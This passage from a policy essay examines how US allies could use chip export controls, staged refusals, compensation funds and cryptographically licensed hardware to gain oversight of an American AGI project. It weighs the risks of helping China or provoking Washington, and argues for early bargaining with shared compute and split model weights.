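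Shared compensation would be expensive. Half of ASML's revenue in 2025 was about €16 billion, and a fund might also have to support TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The fund could not replace American protection, which matters more to Taiwan than export earnings.

Allies could instead pass laws that stop exports automatically when an agreed body finds a breach. A minister who wanted to give in would then have to ask parliament to change the law. Short export licences that lapsed unless inspectors confirmed they still had access could have much the same effect. The government would then refuse by doing nothing, much as Italy refused the use of Sigonella because it had no time to consult parliament. But an automatic law would also stop exports after a false alarm. A pause to check the evidence would reduce that risk, but it would also give Washington time to press the weakest government.

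In a staged refusal, allies would start with a step they could bear, such as delaying new lithography machines, and stop chip deliveries only later. They could threaten the first step more credibly and reverse it more easily. But American companies would also see it as a warning to stock up. If chips kept arriving for six months after the first step, American compute would grow by about 61 per cent before deliveries stopped.

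Licensing built into the chips would deal with the stockpiles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simpler design, in which the chip counts its clock cycles, checks that its licence is digitally signed by the regulator or regulators, and halts when it has used up its allowance. The designers wanted something that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally by updating the software on chips already sold.

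Both papers discuss export controls, but several allies could use the same idea to oversee an American project. Each licence might need signatures from three of five governments, for example. Suppose every new chip needed a fresh licence each month, starting today. If compute grew at the recent rate and no old chips left service, about 62 per cent of American compute would depend on these licences after a year. The allies could then shut down that share within about a month by refusing to renew the licences. An ordinary embargo would take a year to leave the United States equally far below its planned compute, and longer if it had chips in stock.

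The United States would have to trust chips that other governments could switch off. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two security processors for every chip. All instructions would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would watch the factories and examine random samples. If 1,000 chips were compromised, testing one in every thousand chips would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That might deter large-scale cheating, but an attacker who wanted to steal a model might need to compromise only one chip.

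Aarne and Petrie also warn that one bloc could exploit a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that engineers must still solve several technical problems before such chips would be secure and effective.

Politics may be a greater obstacle than engineering. American companies design most AI chips, so the allies could hardly add such a lock without those companies' cooperation. Europeans already object to American control over their systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission as saying that the Commission's technology plans should ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Washington could make the same argument against allied chip licences.

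| Method | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Export licensing, and an EU instrument that officials can choose to use against economic coercion | A law that stops supplies when inspectors lose access |
| Staged refusal | National powers to deny export licences | An agreed sequence for the main chip suppliers |
| Shared compensation | No known fund for this purpose | Payments to states and companies that lose trade |
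| Periodic chip licences | Security modules and some tamper resistance, mostly for commercial use | Licences that several governments must sign, on hardware that rivals trust |

### Would it help China or provoke Washington?

A refusal that slowed an American project could help a Chinese one catch up. A six-month delay would halve a one-year American lead. Carrying out the threat to supply China would help the Chinese project further, and the threat would be least believable from some of the allies whose refusal would matter most. Taiwan, for example, would be strengthening a government that claims its territory.

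Allies could reduce the problem by keeping their own export controls on China and asking Beijing to accept the same inspections. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If China accepted, Washington would risk less by admitting allied inspectors too, but refusing chips to the United States would not make China agree.

Cutting off American companies would also encourage the United States to make more chips at home. ORF Middle East cites a Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, and suggests that sustained pressure may speed up innovation. However, the prototype was not yet commercially viable, about six years after the Dutch stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019. The United States would start from a stronger position because it already makes ASML's light source, some memory and some advanced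 chips. Even so, replacing ASML would probably take many years, longer than most of the decisive periods in the table.

Allied governments may not recognise the problem until it is too late. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers do not appreciate the scope and speed of AI progress. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to risk its alliance with the United States over it. If allied governments change their minds when the project is six months from success, even a joint refusal would reduce the United States' planned compute over that time by only about 6 per cent.

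By then Washington might also have far stronger AI than its allies. Brookings warns that even a carefully framed middle-power initiative could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, use trade measures on semiconductors or apply pressure through security ties. Refusing to supply chips would be much more hostile than such an initiative. The United States could withhold its best models just when other countries needed them to defend their computer networks, and might use those models to attack the networks of countries that refused.

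Stocks of chips and freely available models would help allies keep essential services running, but would not match an American AGI. Forethought suggests that allies could prepare to destroy American data centres if Washington broke a bargain over access. Countries that rely on American forces for their defence could not credibly threaten to bomb American territory, though an off switch that the United States had accepted as part of a joint project might be credible. American retaliation would therefore become more dangerous to allies just when they had most reason to refuse cooperation.

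### Bargaining early or punishing late

Allies would have a better chance if they bargained while the United States still needed them and AGI did not yet seem close. American factories are reducing that need. If those factories could supply half of the planned additions to compute instead of a tenth, a year-long refusal by all four allies would leave the United States with 13 per cent less compute than planned, instead of 24 per cent less.

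Early demands can also be smaller. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that an international project could get most of its benefits by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. The paper's model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run a global satellite network. A small group of countries would agree first, and others would join later.

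Allies could also offer help in return for oversight. Forethought suggests that they could give the joint project priority for scarce chips and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. They could make this extra help conditional on inspections without cutting existing deliveries. Refusing to expand would usually hurt them less than an embargo, and Washington would gain a clear benefit by accepting inspections. WorldECR reports that the US AI Action Plan also aims to "induce allies" to match American export controls, so allies could ask for oversight in return. They may already have missed one chance to bargain, since several joined Pax Silica without any known promise of access to American AGI projects.

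An early bargain would still need enforcement, because Washington could break its promise once it had AGI. Forethought's draft treaty is only an interim agreement, and members could put off agreeing on permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI, when allied leverage might be gone. They would do better to settle those terms before AGI.

The bargain would last longer if it gave allies physical control over part of the project. Forethought's main proposal would put half of the compute in the other founding countries and, if technically feasible, give each founding member part of the encrypted model weights. If the project's compute was growing as fast as that of the developers in the earlier example, losing half of it would set the project back by about six to nine months, and the loss would begin at once instead of after inventories ran out. Splitting the weights would matter even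 more, because the developer would have no complete copy at home to continue with. The United States would have to accept both arrangements in advance, and it would have less reason to do so once it believed it could finish the project alone.
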